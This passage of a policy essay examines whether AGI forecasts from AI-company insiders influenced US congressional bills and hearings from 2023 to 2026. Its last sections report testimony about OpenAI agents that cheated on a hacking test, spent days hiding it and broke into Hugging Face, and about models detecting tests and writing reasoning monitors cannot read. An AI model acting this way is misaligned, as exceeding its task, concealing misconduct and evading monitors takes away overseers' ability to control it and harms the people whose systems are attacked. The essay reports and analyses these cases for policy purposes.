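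Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The foundation said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. But it had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it did not expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

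Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy", but would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and Rounds's office did not respond.

The money plainly put people where they could influence AI policy, but evidence that they turned Congress away from present harms is harder to find. At the September 2024 hearing, only two of the 21 exchanges were about AGI, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework covered facial recognition as well as the most advanced models. The Senate roadmap left out a licensing agency. Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which also counts against the idea that the network was working to protect Anthropic.

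Blumenthal is the most plausible case of influence. His grasp of the risks improved sharply between May and July 2023. A fellow from OpenAI, who did not testify, could have helped him learn that quickly, but so could the May witnesses or his own reading. Bordelon doesn't say when the fellow arrived.

The Washington Examiner later raised a more immediate concern, that some Horizon fellows had worked on controls on chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill on chip sales, and his office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what they work on.

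Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy as a research analyst before she helped to found her centre at Georgetown. The foundation gave the centre $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Zwetsloot had also worked at the centre. The centre says its research and recommendations are completely independent.

None of this suggests that Toner misreported what people at AI companies believed, and Saunders, who had worked at one, gave a similar account. The funding matters more for how much weight a legislator should give to agreement among sources. A senator who heard similar warnings from a Horizon fellow, a RAND researcher and Toner might have counted them as three independent sources, but all three had links to the same foundation, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had come to the subject separately.

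### Was it marketing?

Other critics think talk of near AGI is mainly good for business. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed national security practitioners and quotes one who expected companies to keep manipulating the definition of AGI "to create hype for investment". This is a fair suspicion about Altman and Clark, who spoke for companies that needed investors and customers.

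A financial interest in promoting AGI is a poor explanation for what Saunders and Kokotajlo said. Saunders had resigned, and his testimony about weak security reflected badly on OpenAI. Kokotajlo had risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Resignation alone doesn't remove the financial incentive, though, because a former employee who keeps shares still gains if excitement about AGI raises their value.

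Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still led a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that leading AI researchers had been saying similar things for years.

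The warnings would have been a strange choice as marketing to Congress. Sanders and Casar responded by promising a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The anonymous senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility.

A weaker charge, that employees can sincerely repeat an expectation their company has encouraged because it attracts money and staff, is harder to dismiss. Giving up equity is good evidence that someone believes a forecast, but they could have picked it up from colleagues with the same incentives, and the forecast could still be wrong.

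### What surveys have measured

No published survey seems to have asked congressional staff when they expect AGI, though some have asked about AI policy. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of respondents to a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties. In a later survey, also reported by HillFaith, 63% opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies. Both positions are compatible with any view of when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

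The closest thing to a survey of timelines is by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Between April and July 2026, they collected answers from 111 of the 350 national security practitioners they invited. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032, and 80% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier for that chance.

About 16 of the 111 respondents had worked in Congress as members, staff or employees of a support agency. The 2032 figure is for the whole sample. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so people who already cared about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without proof of safety, supported the project. Even in this group, some rejected AGI as a useful idea for making policy.

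Two other projects looked at members' public statements. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post, used one AI model to collect each member's statements and another to score them. It lists 21 members who took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties, and found nothing substantial on AI from 151 others.

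Five of the 21 members on the list (Blumenthal, Hawley, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda) had questioned witnesses at the hearings of September 2024 or June 2025. The two hearings also had 21 questioners in total (seven senators and fourteen representatives), so 24% of the questioners are on the list, compared with about 3% of the other members of Congress (16 of 514). This difference may not be an effect of the testimony, because members who already care about AGI are more likely to attend, and their remarks at the hearings are part of the public record that the models scored. Tokuda's place on the list, for example, is based on very few statements.

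## Whether the testimony changed security-minded legislators

In 2024 and 2025, members of Congress who work on defence, intelligence and China helped write several proposals on very advanced AI, and one became law. None of the proposals credits the testimony of Toner, Saunders or Clark. The first came out five months before Toner and Saunders testified, and most of the others continued work that had already begun. Hawley changed his position the most after hearing the witnesses, but he gave other reasons for the change.

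| Date | Measure | Sponsors | What it says about AGI | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Nothing | Became the December 2024 bill |
| 19 November 2024 | Manhattan Project-style AGI programme | US–China Economic and Security Review Commission | America should race to build it | Not in the next defence act |
| 19 December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | The same four senators and Hassan | Nothing | Lapsed in January 2025 |
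| 31 July 2025 | Bill for a Pentagon AGI committee | Rounds, with one Democrat | Defines it and asks for a strategy | Reworked into the defence act |
| 29 September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Defines superintelligence and asks how to prevent or manage it | In committee |
| 18 December 2025 | Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Both chambers | Tells the Pentagon to forecast and plan for it | Law; report due 31 January 2027 |

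### The Romney framework

Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote the April 2024 framework with Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and King chaired its subcommittee on nuclear forces. None of the four senators asked the witnesses questions at the September 2024 hearing.

AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the two-page framework, which would cover future models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report large transactions. Developers would have to notify an overseer before training a model, protect it from theft, and get a licence before releasing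 it. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers.

The licence in the framework proposed by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would depend entirely on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators did not mention AGI or loss of control. In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), Bourgon's Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged them to cover autonomous systems that could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them.

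The senators explained their reasons in a letter to Schumer's group, which Senator Angus King's office published in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). They relied on federal agencies, the FBI director, academic studies and two hearings in September 2023. From one hearing they quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory as saying that a small group with powerful AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The other was a national security hearing of the Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, whose *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three witnesses, all from think tanks.

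The witnesses these senators cited included Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher with the licensing proposal, and Dewey Murdick, who ran the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. They had links to the same Open Philanthropy network as Toner, but had not worked at the leading AI companies.

Romney clearly agreed on the need for government action before Toner and Saunders testified. A year earlier, in *Opening Statement* (2023), he showed interest in licensing, asking three witnesses whether the most advanced models should need a licence and who should issue it. He also said there had been "universal agreement" at Schumer's first AI forum, the week before, that government should do something. Altman and other technology executives had attended that forum, so industry insiders may have helped persuade Romney to act. In June 2024, he complained to Roll Call that the United States had done nothing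 to restrict actions with "existential" consequences (*Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024).

### What changed by December 2024

The bill that followed on 19 December is a better test, because its sponsors had three months to consider what Toner and Saunders said. If the testimony had impressed them, they might have added loss of control to the dangers covered or made the testing stricter.

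The bill added radiological threats to the framework's list, but not loss of control. It would create an office in the Commerce Department, under a new Senate-confirmed official, that would give developers a test to run on their own models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test." The office would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards and would be presumed to approve its release. That looks softer than the framework's plain requirement for a licence. Moran said the sponsors had received feedback from across the technology industry, so companies may have influenced the bill through ordinary lobbying.

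U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) also requires the largest data centres to report who owns them and where they are. The threshold is 10²⁰ operations a second, so a data centre just large enough to report could in theory train a covered model in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

In practice, chips run well below their theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the job would take 29 days. The threshold therefore suits the aim of finding every site that could quickly produce such a model. But the bill covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", and the review comes before a company gives outsiders access. A company that kept a model in its own laboratory to automate AI research might therefore never face a review.

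The sponsors cited one hearing in the bill's findings, the one from September 2023. Their silence about Toner and Saunders is therefore more telling than it would be in a bill that cited no hearings. The newest sponsor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, had chaired the 2023 hearing. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later, as Romney retired, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. There is no sign that the September 2024 testimony affected the bill.

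### A Manhattan Project for AGI

A month before that bill, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone much further in its first recommendation, which called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let agencies sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders.

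The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes human-level AI, while the second describes superintelligence. A programme that only had to reach human level could declare success years before one that had to reach superintelligence.

The evidence for a race to AGI was thin. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) documents China's heavy spending on AI, its military ambitions and its shortage of advanced chips. This shows that China wanted to lead in AI, a broader aim than building AGI. The commission's annual report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the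 chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024), but the commission's report did not support his claim.

The commission's account of its sources doesn't mention AI company insiders either. It says the chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, unnamed experts and published research. The hearing's witnesses included an analyst from Toner's centre and the vice chair of a biotechnology commission (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024). Some of the unnamed experts may have worked at AI companies, but the hearing took place seven months before Toner and Saunders testified.

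A former insider may still have influenced the commission without testifying. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI was likely by 2027 and that the US government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence. Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The commission made its proposal five months after the essay was published.

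Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea to his colleagues, gave different reasons to Axios. He said AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, without waiting for the intelligence agencies to warn them. That is a reasonable argument for watching China closely but a weaker one for a race, because an American crash programme might persuade Chinese leaders to start their own. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said who he wanted to have AGI but not how they would control it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

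The proposal shows that near-term AGI had become a respectable subject for China specialists by late 2024. The companies' stated goals, and perhaps Aschenbrenner's essay, are more likely to have caused this than anything said to the Senate in September.

### Hawley and Blumenthal turn to superintelligence

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Their 2023 framework suited any timeline, but a senator who thought AGI was decades away would find parts of this bill very odd. It opens by describing AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Within 90 days of becoming law, it would set up a programme at the Energy Department to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human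 control. It would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise".

The bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence than most definitions do, because it doesn't require the AI to be far more capable than people. The AI must be able to work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Much of what Saunders called AGI would qualify if it could also modify itself.

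Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill by reporting that companies could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asked for, such as code, training data or the model itself, or be fined at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it had done badly in every test. The bill would leave the main decisions for later, requiring the department to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days.

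Some of the definitions are also too loose to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system acts against its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500 would qualify. The department could collect thousands of such incidents and learn little about the dangerous ones. But the bill would apply to developers that had only taken steps to start training a system, so the government might learn about a dangerous model before its release. The Romney bill would have done less to make that possible.

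Blumenthal had worried about uncontrolled AI since at least July 2023. According to the U.S. Senate's record of that month's hearing, he said the image of "an intelligence device out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" had caught people's attention. He told Amodei, Bengio and Russell that these nightmares were "reinforced, in a way, by the testimony" he had read from them. This is the closest any of the members came to acknowledging that insider testimony on this subject had influenced them. But "reinforced" implies that he already had these fears, and by September 2024 he was urging them on his colleagues. His support for the 2025 bill reflects a view he already held, which the 2023 witnesses probably strengthened.

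Hawley changed more. In May 2023 he wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and two months later he described his nightmare as a few corporations controlling it. He praised Toner and Saunders in 2024 but never mentioned AGI at their hearing. A year later he was the lead sponsor of a bill that raises the possibility of nationalising AGI development. The bill was also politically awkward for a Republican because, as FedScoop noted, President Trump was moving away from a safety-centred approach to AI.

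Hawley might have learned some of this from Saunders, who had warned that capable models could hide misbehaviour until after release. The bill lists "scheming behavior", including an AI hiding its true capabilities and objectives, among the incidents to test for. But by then several companies and research groups had published experiments in which models deceived people, and Hawley's staff could have read about those.

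Senator Josh Hawley's own explanation of his AI evaluation bill did not mention AGI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, quotes him as saying that the risks of Big Tech's products "continue to grow unchecked and underreported", and describes the bill's programme as protecting national security, civil liberties and labour. Two weeks earlier he had chaired a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. That hearing fits his public reasons at least as well as an AGI forecast from the previous year. The AGI witnesses may have influenced Hawley, particularly by giving him grounds to distrust the companies' own safety tests, but there is no good evidence that they convinced him AGI was close.

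Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had spent that summer trying to limit AI regulation.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Mike Rounds had more success, partly because he attached his proposal to a bill that Congress always passes. On 31 July 2025 he introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, which would create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) lists one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republicans. Rounds defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. He wanted senior officials to study how AGI might arrive, what adversaries were doing,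 and how the Pentagon should adopt it.

Congress rewrote the proposal and put it in the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) has the final text. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of the military services. It must meet at least every three months. Its work includes planning for systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", forecasting how AI will develop over several time horizons, and finding ways for people to override military AI.

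Section 1535 puts more weight on risk and human control than Rounds's bill did. But it drops "AGI" from the committee's name and omits Rounds's definition, so the Pentagon has to forecast something the law does not define. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) relies on a definition from IBM to explain the term.

The deadlines don't suggest that Congress was in a hurry. The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to form the committee and until 31 January 2027 to report, and the committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. If Congress had planned around Clark's forecast, it would have wanted a report well before the end of 2026, to leave time to act. A January 2027 deadline, inside Clark's window, would suit someone who thought AGI was possible soon but expected to have several more years to prepare.

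Rounds had been working on AI for years. He co-chairs the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, which dates from 2019, and helped run Schumer's forums, including one on national security. His bill carried out much of what the May 2024 roadmap had asked committees to do about AGI, so its origins predate the Toner and Saunders hearing. In Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Todd Young, who helped write the roadmap, described its purpose as keeping America's lead in innovation. The Pentagon committee is also consistent with that purpose.

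The roadmap followed the closed forum of December 2023, which people from Anthropic and OpenAI attended. If company insiders persuaded Rounds to take AGI seriously, they more likely did so at that private meeting than at any public hearing. The evidence shows that agreement existed before the September 2024 testimony.

Other people also wanted the Pentagon committee. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts section 1535 among its successes. Advocacy groups have an incentive to claim credit, but this one was at least lobbying on the bill at the time.

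Another section of the defence act is closer to Saunders's testimony. According to Lawfare, it directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, a danger Saunders had described at OpenAI. But the worry was common by then, and the April 2024 framework had already proposed cybersecurity standards to prevent model theft.

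### Krishnamoorthi, Mace and Brown

Krishnamoorthi sat on the House Intelligence Committee and led the Democrats on the China committee. In April 2025 he and Moolenaar published an investigation of DeepSeek covering censorship, data collection and smuggled chips. In June he announced the AGI Safety Act and showed film clips of a rogue AI army. This looks like a rapid change in emphasis, though he could have been thinking about AGI for longer without saying so.

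thezvi records that Krishnamoorthi did cite an insider, displaying a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about wanting to "build a bunker before we release AGI". Krishnamoorthi then said that companies should build safer AI instead of bunkers. Sutskever never testified at any of these hearings, and his remark had appeared a month earlier in Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. This is better evidence of insider influence than anything in the Senate bills, but the influence came through a journalist. Accounts also differ on how serious Sutskever was, and his remark gave no date for AGI.

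Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity. Opening a hearing on 17 September 2025, she said some experts thought AGI was "just a few years away", while others thought it was decades away or might never come. She named no experts in the official record, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025). She had clearly heard both forecasts like Clark's and the sceptics' case, and she didn't choose between them.

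Samuel Hammond, a witness, then repeated Clark's June forecast to her subcommittee, a rare documented case of an insider's forecast being repeated at a later hearing. Hammond also gave the sort of evidence that members had not asked Clark for. The research group METR had found that the length of task AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks that took human engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would bring that to just over nine hours, longer than a working day, in eight to fourteen months.

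One member, Shontel Brown of Ohio, heard Clark's forecast on both occasions. In June she asked him about training for workers. In September, as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, she gave an opening statement about scams, foreign adversaries and automation in her Cleveland district, but did not mention AGI. She may have thought more about the forecast than she said, but nothing in her public remarks shows it.

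### Other reasons to take AGI seriously

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also explain Congress's interest in AI, and is probably why there were hearings at all. But it can't explain why Hawley addressed superintelligence in a 2025 bill and not in his 2023 framework.

DeepSeek's R1 model fits the later timing better. It appeared in January 2025, too late to influence the commission's proposal, but Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful as the administration considered tighter export controls. The defence act that created the Pentagon's AGI committee also names DeepSeek and forbids the department to use its systems, according to Legis1. The act's AI provisions give no comparable recognition to any witness from an AI company. DeepSeek probably made Congress more worried about China, with some of that worry then carrying over to AGI.

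Members could also get forecasts from company chiefs outside hearings. Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025, a much bolder forecast than any Saunders had given the Senate. A legislator who read the news in December 2024 might therefore have expected AGI sooner than one who had listened to Saunders.

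Public opinion was moving in the same direction. When Romney introduced the December 2024 bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* cited polling in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Blumenthal's 2023 remark about what caught people's attention suggests he was hearing similar fears from the public. Pollsters rarely ask when the danger will arrive, so such polls can explain why a senator was alarmed better than why a senator believed in a particular date.

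Private briefings are harder to rule out because they leave little evidence. They could explain how a fairly technical idea such as scheming got into the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but an aide who had read about the idea could also have suggested it.

People who weren't at the hearings were also becoming more alarmed. In its issue on the June 2025 House hearing, Transformer cited recent articles by Chris Murphy, a Connecticut senator, and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary. Buttigieg wrote that "we are still underreacting on AI". Neither had questioned Clark, and Murphy published before Clark testified. If people who attended the hearings and people who didn't were becoming more alarmed at the same time, testimony can explain only part of the change.

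### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, though Congress had no federal safety law ready to replace them. This would be a strange choice for someone who thought AGI had even a modest chance of arriving by 2027, since it would restrict the states until 2035. Amodei argued similarly in the New York Times in June that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that a ten-year ban was far too blunt.

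The month before they heard Clark testify, all seven Republicans who would question him voted for the bill containing the ban. Their votes are weak evidence of what each of them thought of AI, because the bill was a huge package of taxes and spending that passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia later admitted that she hadn't known the ban was there. She said she would have voted no, because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her reason was close to the best argument in Toner's testimony, though there is no sign that she got it from there.

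At the June hearing, Darin LaHood asked Clark about the ban and warned about a patchwork of state laws. Clark replied that Congress needed a federal framework, and that a ban without one would leave a regulatory vacuum just as powerful AI arrived. This was the year's best opportunity for a forecast to change a legislator's vote. LaHood never had to reveal whether the forecast had changed his, because the Senate removed the ban six days later and the House did not vote on it again.

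The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, but the margin is weak evidence that Congress rejected the idea that AI regulation could wait. Democrats and the independents who sat with them held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to win. Transformer had already named six who were unhappy with the ban: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul, Rick Scott, Ron Johnson and Kevin Cramer. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record in favour of it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

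Of those six, only Hawley and Blackburn had questioned Toner and Saunders. Hawley already wanted people to be able to sue AI companies. Blackburn led the effort to remove the ban, but her main concerns were children and the performers whose voices Tennessee law protects from imitation. Two days before the vote, she had agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for both. She soon withdrew because she thought the exceptions were too weak. If she had believed Saunders's three-year timeline, a five-year ban would have been too long even with stronger exceptions.

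State politicians opposed the ban for similar reasons. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter about threats to young people, scams against the elderly, and the livelihoods of workers and artists. The lawmakers also argued that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress. That speed would matter a great deal if AGI were close, but they were mostly defending laws on existing problems.

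The House's passage of the ban is good evidence that short timelines had not persuaded Congress as a whole. Senators had plenty of other reasons to reject it, so its defeat is not evidence that short timelines had persuaded them. For Hawley and Blackburn, the evidence shows that they were already opposed.

The idea came back in September 2025, when the Consumer Technology Association asked Mace's subcommittee for another ten-year pause. Hammond repeated Clark's forecast at the same hearing. By late November, Republican leaders were considering putting a ban in the defence bill, and the White House was preparing an executive order. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed both and pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed California's new safety law and that OpenAI had reacted favourably to it (Matsui, 2025).

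Congress left the ban out of the defence act, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. The act directed the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but placed no safety requirements on the companies trying to build it. In an August 2026 letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), a group of senators was still telling the administration that a proper process for evaluating the most advanced models "requires a statutory framework".

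## The September 2026 Senate hearing and the record of the earlier dates

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. Witnesses from 2023 to 2025 had mostly described things that might happen, but Kokotajlo testified two months after OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. His hearing therefore shows how senators respond to a forecast when it follows an accident.

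Hawley could not set the agenda of the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Toner and Saunders, but he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. At least eight senators took part. Four of them (Blumenthal, Joni Ernst of Iowa, Gary Peters of Michigan and Rick Scott of Florida) also sat on the Armed Services Committee, compared with one of the seven questioners in September 2024.

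### The Hugging Face incident

Chris Painter, president of METR, gave the fullest account of the incident, which OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate. According to Liu, Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell worked when she testified in 2024. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

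Only about 7% of the agents took part in the break-in, though that was enough to carry it out. With so few involved, an evaluator who examined a handful of agents could easily have picked only ones that behaved well.

Painter gave senators facts rather than AGI timelines. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". But the record was incomplete. Reuters had reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without saying so. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public.

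### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo began by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and planned to do it by having AI do the research. He said AI already wrote almost all of their code, and the companies were starting to train it to do the rest of the research process. He and his team thought the companies could succeed "any year now", and his personal guess was a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

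He then described what success would look like. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members, and a company with automated research could run groups hundreds of times larger. Today's researchers are like managers with AI employees, but Kokotajlo thought they would become more like a board of directors, overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI and relying on AI-written explanations. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations.

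This would be dangerous if the AI had goals of its own. Kokotajlo said that the agents in July knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway, although they had apparently had some alignment training and had reasonable scores on alignment tests. He gave three reasons to expect such behaviour to become harder to catch:

- Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about behaviour elsewhere.
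- Researchers can often follow a model's plans by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming better than people at hacking, so they may be able to alter the evidence.

Only the first step of the argument is a forecast. A senator who thought automated research would arrive in 2040 could accept the rest and conclude there was more time to prepare.

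The July incident supports Kokotajlo's claim that agents pursue unauthorised goals, but it is less clear evidence that people will fail to notice. The agents largely failed to hide what they had done, because investigators could count them and read their messages. However, the investigators did this after the break-in, and the agents had left a record that people could read. Kokotajlo worried that in a year or two agents might not leave a readable record.

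### His two proposals

Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park while the park refused to discuss its other dinosaur escapes. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose incident logs, how much computing power they gave to alignment and control research, and information that would help outsiders predict improvements in their systems.

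The last item would have helped in the earlier hearings, where Clark and Saunders gave dates that members could not check. With regular figures on how much research AI was doing, a committee could make its own forecast.

His second proposal was to move computing power away from the race to automate research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. That would be a fivefold cut at first, but the same 10% would allow more research as a company bought more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, research would regain its original amount after about 2.3 years (2^2.3 ≈ 5). Officials would also have to decide what counted as research, since training a model to find flaws in other models, for example, could be safety work or a step towards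 automating AI research.

Kokotajlo said that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. He wanted the government to intervene, and said the test of success would be a visible slowdown in progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI. This was more than Toner or Saunders had asked for. In July Kokotajlo's organisation had gone further still, calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

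### Hobbhahn's two years

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models. He told senators that the leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by September 2028. This was close to Kokotajlo's date, but the word "could" doesn't show how likely Hobbhahn thought it was.

Hobbhahn had better evidence than the witnesses of 2024. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reported that when researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. This seems to be the same test that Clark cited in his addendum for the House China committee. Clark reported a 200% speedup for Claude Opus 4, which is also three times as fast, and a 400% speedup, or five times as fast, for an experienced human engineer. If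 the tests are the same, Anthropic's models went from 60% of the human result to about ten times that result in eleven months.

Clark's trend therefore continued long after he testified, although speeding up code is still only a narrow part of research.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI was from communicating in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. When Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Training another model to translate was possible, but he thought this approach would be very brittle.

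Gallego asked about the timing of something more specific than any senator had asked about in 2024. His question was narrow enough to have a factual answer, unlike Blumenthal's question about human-level AI.

### Hawley on liability

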